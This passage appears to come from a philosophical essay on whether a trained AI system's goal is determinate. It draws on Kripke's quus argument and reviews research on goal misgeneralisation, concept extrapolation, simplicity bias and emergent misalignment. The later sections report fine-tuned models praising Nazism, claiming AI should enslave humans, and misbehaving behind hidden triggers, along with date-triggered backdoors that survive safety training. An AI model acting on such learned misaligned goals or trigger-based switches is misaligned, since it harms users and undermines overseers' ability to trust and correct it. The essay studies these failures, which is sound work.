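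The engineers could include pictures of long parts, perhaps made by stretching old ones, but they might still miss a length check by looking for the wrong kind of structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that multiply modulo a prime number. These networks seemed to lack any simple structure until researchers replaced the mathematical tool that suits addition with the one that suits multiplication. The networks treat numbers as powers of a single number, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 4 is 3<sup>4</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>6</sup>, which is 1. A search limited to linear mappings could similarly miss a length check that takes another form, but an unlimited search would find one in almost any network.

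A proof that no information about length reaches the verdict would be much stronger evidence than a failed search. It would show that the machine could not be acting on C* or on any variant with the switch at another length. Such a proof passes the redescription test, as does the camera that scales every part to the same size. But it would be difficult to produce for a network that takes in whole pictures, unless the engineers had designed the network to ignore length.

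Even then, Kripke's sceptic could say that the machine's goal is C* and that it lacks the means to pursue it. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions that help to answer him: an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the property. If nothing in the machine carries information about length, nothing in it represents length, and it is hard to see how its goal could include a clause about length. This seems the best way to defend Lewis's naive answer with facts about the machine's internal workings. It assumes, however, that a goal has to be built out of things the machine represents. Lewis would not have required this, because he attributed desires on the basis of behaviour and circumstances.

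The condition about misrepresentation raises Kripke's question about malfunctions again. Suppose the network follows the algorithm for C, except that a certain shadow puts it into its "cracked" state. An algorithm that includes the shadow as an exception fits the network better, and under that algorithm the machine makes no mistake. To call the verdict an error, we have to prefer the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest we might do so because the larger system treats the verdict as an error and tends to correct it, or because the algorithm without the exception is simpler and predicts more. But a finished sorting machine that gets no feedback on its verdicts has no tendency to correct them, and simplicity again has to be measured in some language.

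### One state, two labels

Looking for a length check can't separate C from H, because neither goal needs one. The simplest algorithms for C and H also have the same structure, in which the picture determines one yes-or-no variable and the variable determines the verdict. Only our label for the variable differs: "cracked" in one algorithm and "the inspector would call it cracked" in the other. Swapping internal states can't tell these algorithms apart, because it tests how the variable affects the verdict, which doesn't depend on the label. If the state doesn't respond to very fine cracks, it may be a crack detector with poor resolution or a perfect detector of what the inspector would say.

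*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its meaning. Interpretability is much better at finding the form. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. Researchers could decode a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's location from its internal states, and its moves broadly agreed with this map. This is good evidence that the agent used information about where the square was. But the researchers already knew to label that location "the goal" because they had set the task. The same state could equally stand for the square that the instructions mention, or the square where the task ends.

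Internal evidence could sometimes favour H. Suppose the inspector had missed some cracks late in each shift, and the machine received the time of day along with each picture. If the engineers found that a late hour made the network less responsive to faint cracks, they would have good reason to think it was tracking the inspector. Finding no such effect would not favour C as strongly, because a machine can match an inspector's labels without representing anything else about the inspector.

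## Shared practice, correction and keeping several readings open

Kripke thought the search for a fact that makes someone mean plus was bound to fail. His solution was to ask instead when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus, and what they gain by saying it.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Suppose Jones is learning to add. On Kripke's account, other people may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums. He can make some mistakes, as long as they look like slips in a procedure he shares with everyone else. If he answers 115 to 68 + 57, he has probably forgotten to carry. If he answers 5, nobody can see what he was trying to do. Others will correct him, and if he keeps giving answers like that, they will stop saying he means addition.

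Saying that a grocer means addition helps people decide whom to trade with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who wants to buy five apples needs to tell grocers who count as others do from grocers with quus-like habits. Saying that a grocer means addition draws this distinction without requiring a fact in the grocer's head that singles out plus.

In the factory, the machine's decisions have matched the inspector's on 10,000 parts, so the engineers are entitled to say that its goal is to remove cracked parts. They would be just as entitled to say this about a machine that will keep the first long cracked part it encounters. When that happens, they will retrain the machine or withdraw the claim.

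Under the sceptical solution, the engineers therefore know when to attribute a goal and when to withdraw the attribution, but they have no assurance about the first long part. People who trust a grocer with large sums have more evidence, because most people who add small numbers correctly also add larger ones correctly. The engineers may have no comparable evidence about a new kind of machine.

### The charge of incoherence

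Boghossian and, more recently, Anandi Hattiangadi have argued that nobody can coherently deny that there are any facts about meaning. Their argument covers two forms of this denial.

One option is to say that every statement of the form "Jones means addition" is false but useful to make. Speakers would then follow a substitute norm, such as making the statement only when Jones's answers agree with theirs. But if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is none about whether they follow the substitute norm, so that norm can't explain why the practice is useful.

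The other is to say that these statements don't describe facts but serve some other purpose, such as admitting Jones to the community of people one can trade with. But a sentence that serves another purpose can still be used correctly or incorrectly. The Encyclopedia's example is a musician, Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" We would normally think he speaks correctly if he plans to write a fugue. On a grue-like alternative, he speaks correctly before a certain time if he plans a fugue, and after that time if he plans a novel. Something has to make the normal condition the right one, and it seems that this would have to be a fact about meaning.

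Allan Gibbard, who explains claims about meaning in terms of plans for using words, replies by comparing meaning to ethics. Someone might hold that being good consists in being pleasurable. This explains goodness in natural terms, even if calling it the correct explanation expresses an attitude. Gibbard thinks meaning could work the same way. This doesn't obviously help with Glenn, because we still need to know what makes a plan for using words ordinary rather than grue-like.

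George Wilson thinks Kripke refuted only one picture of meaning, in which speakers first single out a property and then adopt it as the standard for a word. In Wilson's view, there are still facts about meaning, but what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics have objected that this risks making whatever people end up saying correct, and that Kripke's sceptic can attack Wilson's facts as easily as those in the picture he rejects.

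The charge seems strong against someone who denies facts about meaning everywhere, but it is much weaker against someone who takes human meaning for granted and applies the sceptical solution only to machines. The engineers' word "goal" would then have ordinary standards of correct use, and one could coherently say that there is no further fact about what the machine's goal is. But Kripke's argument applies to anything with content, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from Dennett's doubts about what the frog's goal is.

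### Taking meaning as basic

John McDowell, Barry Stroud and Crispin Wright reject the assumption that facts about meaning need an explanation in other terms. On their views, Jones can mean addition without anything more basic making this so. Kripke considered an answer of this kind and called it desperate. He thought it left the state of meaning addition completely mysterious, and he couldn't see how any finite state could resist a quus-like interpretation.

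McDowell replies that Kripke assumes whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can separate right answers from wrong ones. He argues that this assumption produces the regress and that we should give it up. Stroud thinks the sceptic is asking for something impossible, namely facts that people could recognise without understanding any language and then use to learn what their words mean. Wright's account is more positive. He proposes that a person's best judgment about what they intend determines what they intend, which would explain why people usually know their own intentions without looking for evidence.

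Boghossian objects that following a rule seems to involve inferring what it requires in the case at hand. Inferring is itself rule-following, so each inference would require another. Alexander Miller answers that someone trained in a practice can apply its rules without further inference. He doesn't think philosophers can explain that training without already using the notion of meaning.

This seems fairly plausible for people. An engineer who hears "take out the cracked ones" just takes them out. But it is very little help to someone who has to predict what a machine will do. Even if having goal C is a basic fact about the machine, the engineers still need a way to find out whether it has that goal. Boghossian came to think that facts about meaning, if they are determinate, are not fixed by any other facts. Applied to goals, this would allow two machines that were alike in every other respect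 to have different goals, and no test could tell them apart. Non-reductionists don't have to accept that, but they don't provide a test either.

Some of these views bear on whether the machine has a goal at all. Claudine Verheggen argues that thinking requires an awareness that one could be mistaken, which a person can get only by talking with someone else about a world they share. Hannah Ginsborg's partly reductive view is that meaning something by a word consists in being disposed to use it in certain ways and taking those uses to be appropriate. The sorting machine doesn't talk to anyone, and presumably doesn't take its verdicts to be appropriate. If goals have the same requirements as thought and meaning on these views, the machine has neither C nor C* as its goal, though the engineers would still want to know what it will do with a cracked part of 60 cm. It is harder to say whether a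 language model that argues with users about its mistakes meets these requirements.

### What the designers meant

The designers' instruction to remove cracked parts, whatever their length, is open to the same doubt as the machine's goal. If no fact inside the machine settles its goal, we can't assume that a fact inside each designer settles what the designers meant the goal to be.

Shared practice seems a better candidate. If one engineer proposed keeping long parts with cracks, the others would say that she had misunderstood and show her a drawing or a customer's complaint. When an X-ray reveals a crack that the inspector missed, they tell him he was wrong, and he agrees. These corrections count against H as well as C*, because if the group meant H, the inspector's honest verdict could never be wrong.

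But practice doesn't settle every case. Suppose the factory starts coating its parts, and sometimes the coating cracks while the steel stays sound. Some engineers call these parts cracked and others don't, and both can claim to be using the word as before. Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering", and he calls extending a concept past it "concept extrapolation". In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he points out that an old concept can sometimes be extended in several ways. The everyday notion of temperature led both to the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. He also gives a moral example, the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers successful even though it went well beyond what the original writers intended.

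If Wilson is right that meaning gets settled over time, there may be no fact yet about whether the designers wanted parts with cracked coatings removed. A machine that asks them would then be prompting them to decide, rather than finding out what they already meant.

### History and social setting

The machine has a history within the engineers' community, though it is not a member. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that facts like these, which lie outside an AI system, determine what its outputs are about. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers, with about 150,000 connections, and the calculation that produced the number, but neither answers her question.

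The training history looks more relevant. SmartCredit's programmers adjusted the network until its scores came close to those human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With a different training set, the same initial network might have learned to evaluate people's politics or work out their favourite films. Cappelen and Dever build on Kripke's theory, defended a decade before his book on Wittgenstein, that what a word refers to depends on its causal history. They think existing theories of this kind are too closely modelled on human beings, and propose more abstract versions that would also fit machines.

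The sorting machine's training history favours C over C* only if it includes how the labels came about, since every cracked part in the training record was also cround. The inspector was looking for cracks and would have looked for them on longer parts too. So this argument relies on the inspector's dispositions and on the practice that trained him.

The history doesn't clearly favour C over H. A crack caused the inspector's judgment, which caused the label, which changed the network, so both the crack and the judgment are part of the machine's causal history. SmartCredit raises the same question, because its score might be about creditworthiness or about what a human assessor would have said. The social setting helps here, because the bank lends on the basis of the score. If people with high scores kept defaulting, the bank would say the scores were wrong, even if human assessors would have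 agreed with the scores.

This account explains well what the score means to the people who use it, but it is less convincing about what goal the machine has learned. If engineers could give the machine goal C just by treating its verdicts as reports of cracks, it would have that goal however it behaved, and nobody could discover that it had learned the wrong one. It seems better to determine what an output means from its history and use, and to treat C and H as rival hypotheses about what the machine is tracking.

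### Asking which reading was meant

If shared practice determines what the designers meant, engineers could try to connect the machine to that practice. The machine could keep several readings of its goal instead of committing to one during training, and ask a person when the readings conflict.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes the problem of noticing an inductive ambiguity, where the training examples fit more than one plausible concept. Its example is an old and probably untrue story about a neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days, so the network learned to detect sunshine instead. A person looking at the same pictures might have noticed both patterns and asked which one mattered.

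Many learning systems already ask questions, but usually about borderline cases of the concept they have settled on, which wouldn't help if that concept were wrong. In Arbital's example, a system meant to recognize tanks has settled on brightness instead. It might show its user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user would say that none of them were tanks, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures show tanks.

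In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the story by training an image classifier on bright pictures with tanks and dark ones without. The classifier did badly on new pictures in which tanks and brightness did not go together. Their algorithm then used these new pictures, without labels, to find a second reading of the original labels. It also picked out the two pictures on which the readings disagreed most, and a person could tell which reading was right by looking at just those two.

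Armstrong's group also tried the algorithm on smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. An ordinary network would be likely to learn the colour, which is much simpler. The algorithm separated the two readings anyway, giving one classifier for the expression and another for the colour. A related test, Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, replaces the bars with the words "HAPPY" and "SAD". The group's method scored 0.925 at recovering both readings when only 10% of the unlabelled pictures had a face and a word that conflicted. (Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.)

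The method has also worked for an agent that acts. In the video game CoinRun, an agent must get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. Their algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and proposed both readings of the goal.

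| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues both readings | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reading that a person chose | 71.70% |

The person's choice between two pictures supplied one bit of information. The last agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It also had extra training on the new levels, but only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. It would turn back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is good evidence that the method changed the agent's goal and didn't just make it better at the game.

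### A shortlist needs a ranking

All these successes involved two readings, but endlessly many readings fit the training data. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that settling on two is "a human judgment of what features are important". His example is a set of pictures with one digit above another, in which two zeros are labeled "zero" and two ones are labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could also use the upper left curve of the top digit, or any of hundreds of other details.

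Armstrong answers that unlabelled data show which features matter. If many of the pictures the system later receives have a zero above a one, it needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If the pictures instead show digits with their left and right halves mixed up, it needs other distinctions. This is a sensible way to narrow down the ordinary readings, because the system can ignore differences that never come up.

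Keeping several readings open doesn't by itself rule out the gerrymandered ones. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to sort 100 long parts into those to remove and those to leave, and exactly half of them remove any given part. Each answer from the engineers therefore rules out half of the remaining ways, and after 99 answers two are left, which differ on the last part. A machine that kept all of them open would have to ask about every part, and would still have learned nothing about the next one to arrive. With a shortlist of 1,000 readings, ten well-chosen questions could be enough, and with two readings it takes only one.

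The machine therefore needs a way to choose a shortlist of readings. It could use simplicity weights in a chosen language, or the entrenchment of predicates in human speech. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses statistical independence. It trains a network with two or more outputs, each of which must fit the labels, and pushes the outputs to be independent on unlabelled data from the new setting. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one output may learn to classify by the animal and the other by the background. A label for a cow in a desert then shows which output to use. On some tasks where two features always went together in training, this method did better with four new labels than two other methods did with 128.

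Lee and colleagues saw that requiring disagreement alone would not be enough, because the second output could reverse the first on all the new data. Requiring independence excludes such a pair, since each output could be predicted from the other. C and C* are such a pair if the new data consist only of long parts. But if the new data contain equal numbers of short cracked, short sound, long cracked and long sound parts, C* removes half of the parts that C removes and half of the parts that C keeps, so the two readings are independent. They are the only independent pair among the readings that depend just on cracks and length and fit the short parts. C and H, by contrast, agree about nearly every part, so the method would tend not to produce both.

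In practice, a network would probably not learn C* as its second output, because networks learn some functions more readily than others. But the independence criterion itself gives C* a perfect score.

Appealing to Wittgenstein doesn't remove the need for a ranking either. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) proposes a method for continuing a series of datasets. The method describes each dataset by statistics such as its size and how strongly it clusters, then extends the trends while staying close to the earlier datasets. This may work well, but the choice of statistics and of how to extend them settles which continuation to prefer, as training and correction do in Wittgenstein's account.

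A ranking based on human practice is appropriate here, even though it was a poor guide to the machine's own goal, because the aim is to find out what people meant. The shortlist should contain what people are likely to mean, so it should include both H and C, and it can leave out C*.

### Late answers and mistaken ones

Asking helps only if the answer comes in time. If a machine with goal C* lets a cracked part through, the part may be in an aircraft before anyone complains. It is usually safe to let children make mistakes in arithmetic and correct them afterwards.

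The machine could try to satisfy every reading on its shortlist. This works fairly well in CoinRun, where an agent can pick up the coin and then go right. It doesn't work for C and C*, which give opposite verdicts on every long part, so the best the machine could do is ask about those parts and set them aside until somebody answers. And if no reading on the shortlist mentions length, the machine won't identify long parts as something to ask about.

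The person who answers may also be mistaken. Suppose the machine has both C and H on its shortlist, finds a part with a crack too fine for the inspector to see, and asks him about it. He honestly says the part is sound, as H implied he would, although the right answer under C is "cracked". If the machine treats his answer as correct, it will discard C, the intended goal. Asking him about more such parts would only reinforce the mistake.

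Armstrong discusses a similar problem with a system trained on videos of happy people. One reading of its goal, that it should produce more such videos, always fits the training data perfectly. He believes the next strongest candidate would be that it should make people happy, and that engineers could rule out the first reading fairly easily, but he says he has not proved this.

The factory can check the inspector against an X-ray, but there may be no equivalent for raters who judge whether a system is honest. The machine could also ask the inspector whether he wants it to remove all cracked parts or only those he would notice. He would say all of them, and his eyesight wouldn't affect the answer. But a machine that already had goal H would have no reason to change its behaviour. The answer would matter to a machine whose goal was to follow whichever reading the designers meant. That goal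 also has a simple rival, which is to follow whichever reading the designers would say they meant. The two goals can favour different readings whenever someone can mislead the designers about what the readings involve.

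## What trained networks do when training leaves the goal open

Most trained systems act without checking which goal their designers meant. To find out how they act, researchers can train networks on data that fit several goals and then test them where those goals conflict. A network might turn out to have the intended goal, a simple rival like H, or a gerrymandered goal like C*.

### Agents that ran past the coin

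Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and afterwards it was put in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. Armstrong and colleagues later found a similar small advantage over an agent that moves right at random, and they suggest that it may just come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

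An agent that runs to the end of the level could be pursuing either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The network also had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. So the actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right, the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fits the goal of getting the coin. As with the sorting network and its faulty camera, the goal depends on which part of the system we ask about.

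Other agents failed in similar ways. One trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. Another trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. A third got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

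Shah and colleagues found a comparable failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without giving it any extra training. They gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples fit both the goal of asking for whatever is missing and the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

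### What these failures leave out

All these goals are simple rivals to the intended one. "Move right" and "go to the yellow thing" contain no arbitrary switch, and a person looking at the training data could have thought of them in advance. Langosco and colleagues expected this, suggesting that networks tend to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they involve simpler features or because they give the agent something to pursue more often, as keys do.

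But the researchers chose the tasks because they had a plausible substitute goal in mind. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

The definition of goal misgeneralisation also makes gerrymandered goals hard to find. Langosco and colleagues count an agent's failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation only if its behaviour is more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing some goal from a list than on the assumption that it is following an arbitrary table of moves. When they tested the definition in a simple grid, the goals on the list were squares to reach. If an agent had learned to get the coin when it was at the right-hand end and to run in circles otherwise, they would probably have classified this as a loss of ability. So the fact that nobody has reported a goal like C*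 in these studies is weaker evidence against such goals than it seems.

The failures were also consistent, which is stronger evidence. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training with different random starting values and got the same behaviour. As with the twenty sorting machines, this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, so something in the networks or the training must be narrowing the possibilities in the same way each time.

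### Measuring the bias towards simple functions

One candidate is a bias towards simplicity. *Simplicity* here means a measured property of the functions that networks compute, not the formal prior, which depends on a choice of programming language.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) introduced a way to measure the bias towards simple functions in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, so we can write any function of them as a list of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) such lists. The method is to set a network's parameters at random, without training, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times.

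Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this 100 million times in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Some functions came up very often, and these were simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice.

They measured simplicity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is related to how computers shrink files. The method reads the list of answers from left to right and divides it into chunks, starting a new chunk whenever it can no longer copy the next stretch from earlier in the list. A list with a regular pattern needs far fewer chunks than a random-looking one. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as this measure of complexity rose, and other measures gave similar results.

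Mingard and colleagues tested whether a bias in untrained networks still matters after training by varying the strength of the bias. In one type of network, giving the starting parameters a wider spread weakens the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the correct function was fairly simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

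Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions together were still more probable than the simple ones. With the strong bias, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in larger networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs.

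### Does the bias exclude C*?

To apply the chunk count to the factory, suppose the machine has seven yes-or-no inputs, the first meaning "cracked" and the second "long". For C, the list of answers is 64 keeps followed by 64 removes, which makes three chunks. For C*, it is 32 keeps, 64 removes and 32 keeps, which makes four. If we put "long" before "cracked", C's list becomes four alternating blocks of 32, and both functions have four chunks.

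Both are therefore among the simplest of the 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> functions, and which one looks simpler can depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. A randomly set network of this kind treats all its inputs alike, so its probabilities don't depend on that order. But the compression measure only approximates those probabilities, and it is too coarse to separate C from C*. The bias is good evidence against the enormous number of irregular ways to treat long parts, but much weaker evidence against C* in particular. Mingard and colleagues also drew their training inputs from the whole range, which in the factory would have included long parts.

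The way training adjusts a network gives a better reason to doubt that the machine would learn C*. The usual method changes the parameter on an input in proportion to the value of that input. If "long" is 0 for every training part, training never adjusts the parameters on it to fit the labels, and they keep their small random starting values or shrink. The network does learn to respond to "cracked", so it will probably treat a long cracked part like any other cracked part.

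Suppose the engineers build sensors that report "cround" and "long" instead. All the training parts are short, so the network learns to respond to "cround", again ignoring "long", and it acts on C*. People who had always said "cround" would make the same two predictions, because the predictions depend on what the sensors send to the network and not on anyone's vocabulary. The argument is less clear-cut for a machine that receives whole images, because a real camera sends thousands of pixel values and length affects many of them, but it still shows what kind of fact would favour C.

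The simplicity bias gives no similar protection against H. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the function that strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. If a simpler rival to the intended goal fits the same training data, the bias that helps exclude irregular goals will also pull the network towards the rival.

### Paying for description length

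Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary training is biased enough to keep a network at exactly the right rule. They used six small artificial languages, one of which consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they started with a network that already predicted each next symbol perfectly and checked whether further optimisation would change it.

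Engineers often add a penalty to the training score to discourage a network from fitting accidents in its data. The standard penalties, called L1 and L2, grow with the size of the parameters or with their squares. Abudy and colleagues compared these with a penalty on description length, the number of bits needed to write the network down. They wrote each parameter as a fraction, so 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes more bits than 1/10 even though it is smaller. This penalty doesn't vary smoothly, so ordinary training can't handle it, and they instead used a search that makes random changes to networks and keeps the best ones.

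The table shows how far the final networks were from the best possible score on test strings, for three of the six languages:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| two kinds of matched brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| a fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

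The description-length penalty also came closest on the other three languages, although some of the gaps were small. The networks without it usually scored better on the training strings than the true rule does, because they fit coincidences in the sample instead of the rule. Ordinary training with L1, L2 or no penalty also moved away from the correct solution in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could test this.

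This suggests a fourth possible outcome besides the intended goal, a simple rival and a gerrymandered goal. A network may learn an approximation that follows the rule closely on familiar cases and less closely on unfamiliar ones, without switching to any other particular rule.

Every search in the experiment began with a network that already had the right rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a description-length penalty would help a network find it. Like any measure of length, the penalty also depends on the choice of language, and it would favour H over C if H is shorter.

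### Narrow training with broad effects

Large language models have already learned a great deal before engineers give them a new task, which changes what is easy for them to learn. For example, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every request was paired with an answer containing code with a security flaw and no warning to the user.

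These data fit both a narrow reading, on which the model should write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, and a broad reading, on which it should behave badly in general. Most people would have expected the narrow one. The fine-tuned model did write insecure code in over 80% of new coding tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight questions, a judge model rated 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

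They compared these models with several controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect. In their tests, models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also didn't show it if the user in the training conversations had asked for that code, for example to teach a class. The same code therefore had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant's intentions.

Other groups have produced the same effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice underwent nearly the same internal changes. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they found a single direction in one model's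 internal states that carried the misalignment. Adding it to the ordinary model made up to 50% of its responses misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model took the misalignment away.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a later argument from Soligo's group that a model learns the broad reading, even when the training covered only the narrow one, because the broad solution is easier for the training process to find. This fits the evidence about internal states. If a model already has something like a general setting for harmful behaviour, training can fit all 6,000 examples by turning it up. To learn the narrow reading, the model would have to turn the setting up only for code.

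Like C*, the narrow reading treats cases differently on either side of a boundary that the training data don't mark. The boundary between code and conversation is much less arbitrary than one at 57 cm, yet the models often generalized across it. This counts against the idea that networks readily add switches of their own.

But GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers 80% of the time, and its answers got worse when the researchers asked for them in a code-like format. Neither reading fits such a model well. Its behaviour seems to be a mixture, with the broad reading having more influence when a question is more like the training data.

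### Switches that the data contain

Networks can learn to switch their behaviour if the training data include the switch. Models that researchers trained to change their behaviour at a certain date still did so after safety training.

Trained networks can also learn to change their behavior in response to a cue that nobody meant to teach them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip.

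They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the instructions asked for the answer as Python text, the rate was 25.0%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43.3%. Models trained on 10,000 helpful conversations *after* the insecure code also looked safe in standard tests but misbehaved when a question looked like code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the earlier study.

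These results show that networks can represent goals with a switch in them, so if the sorting machine doesn't learn C*, it won't be because C* is too complicated for it. They also suggest that a network is likely to learn a switch when training rewards it for doing so. The recipes contained examples from both sides of the boundary, with poison on only one side, so a model that ignored the difference would have scored badly. The factory's training data contain only short parts, so a machine gains nothing in training by distinguishing them from long ones.

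The models also learned different boundaries from the ones in the data. Training separated fish recipes from other recipes, and the models extended that distinction to shipping and fishing trips. They had apparently learned a theme rather than a rule about ingredients. If factory training did produce a switch, it might similarly apply to anything that resembled the parts on one side of 57 cm, rather than cut off exactly at that length.

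### Addition beyond the training lengths

Barman and colleagues use the quus argument to deny that accuracy on new test cases shows which rule a model has learned. They also tested ten open models on arithmetic, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models had no tools, and the Qwen models' reasoning mode was switched off, so the scores don't show the limits of current AI. The experiments are still useful because they separate getting the right answer from applying the rule.

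In one test, the models had to add two numbers column by column, following an explicit procedure and writing down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with the correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 in the answer at every step, so its working led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It must have found the sum in some other way, perhaps by the kind of crude rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside Llama3-8B. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 out of 100 right.

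A second test used 214 pairs of word problems. In one problem, Janet gets a eggs each day, eats b, bakes with c and sells the rest for d dollars each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a problem with a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they only had to solve the new problems, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct, but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to write and apply a formula.

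When the numbers had up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score for applying its formulas fell to 43.5%. It scored 45.3% when it solved the problems directly with the same values, so the main difficulty seems to have been arithmetic with very large numbers rather than using the formulas.

The test closest to Kripke's puzzle involved training small models on addition up to a certain number of digits, then giving them longer numbers:

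| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at training lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The first two models look much like machines that have learned quus. Their answers mostly match addition up to a boundary and almost never match it after that. Barman and colleagues say the quus problem predicts this collapse.

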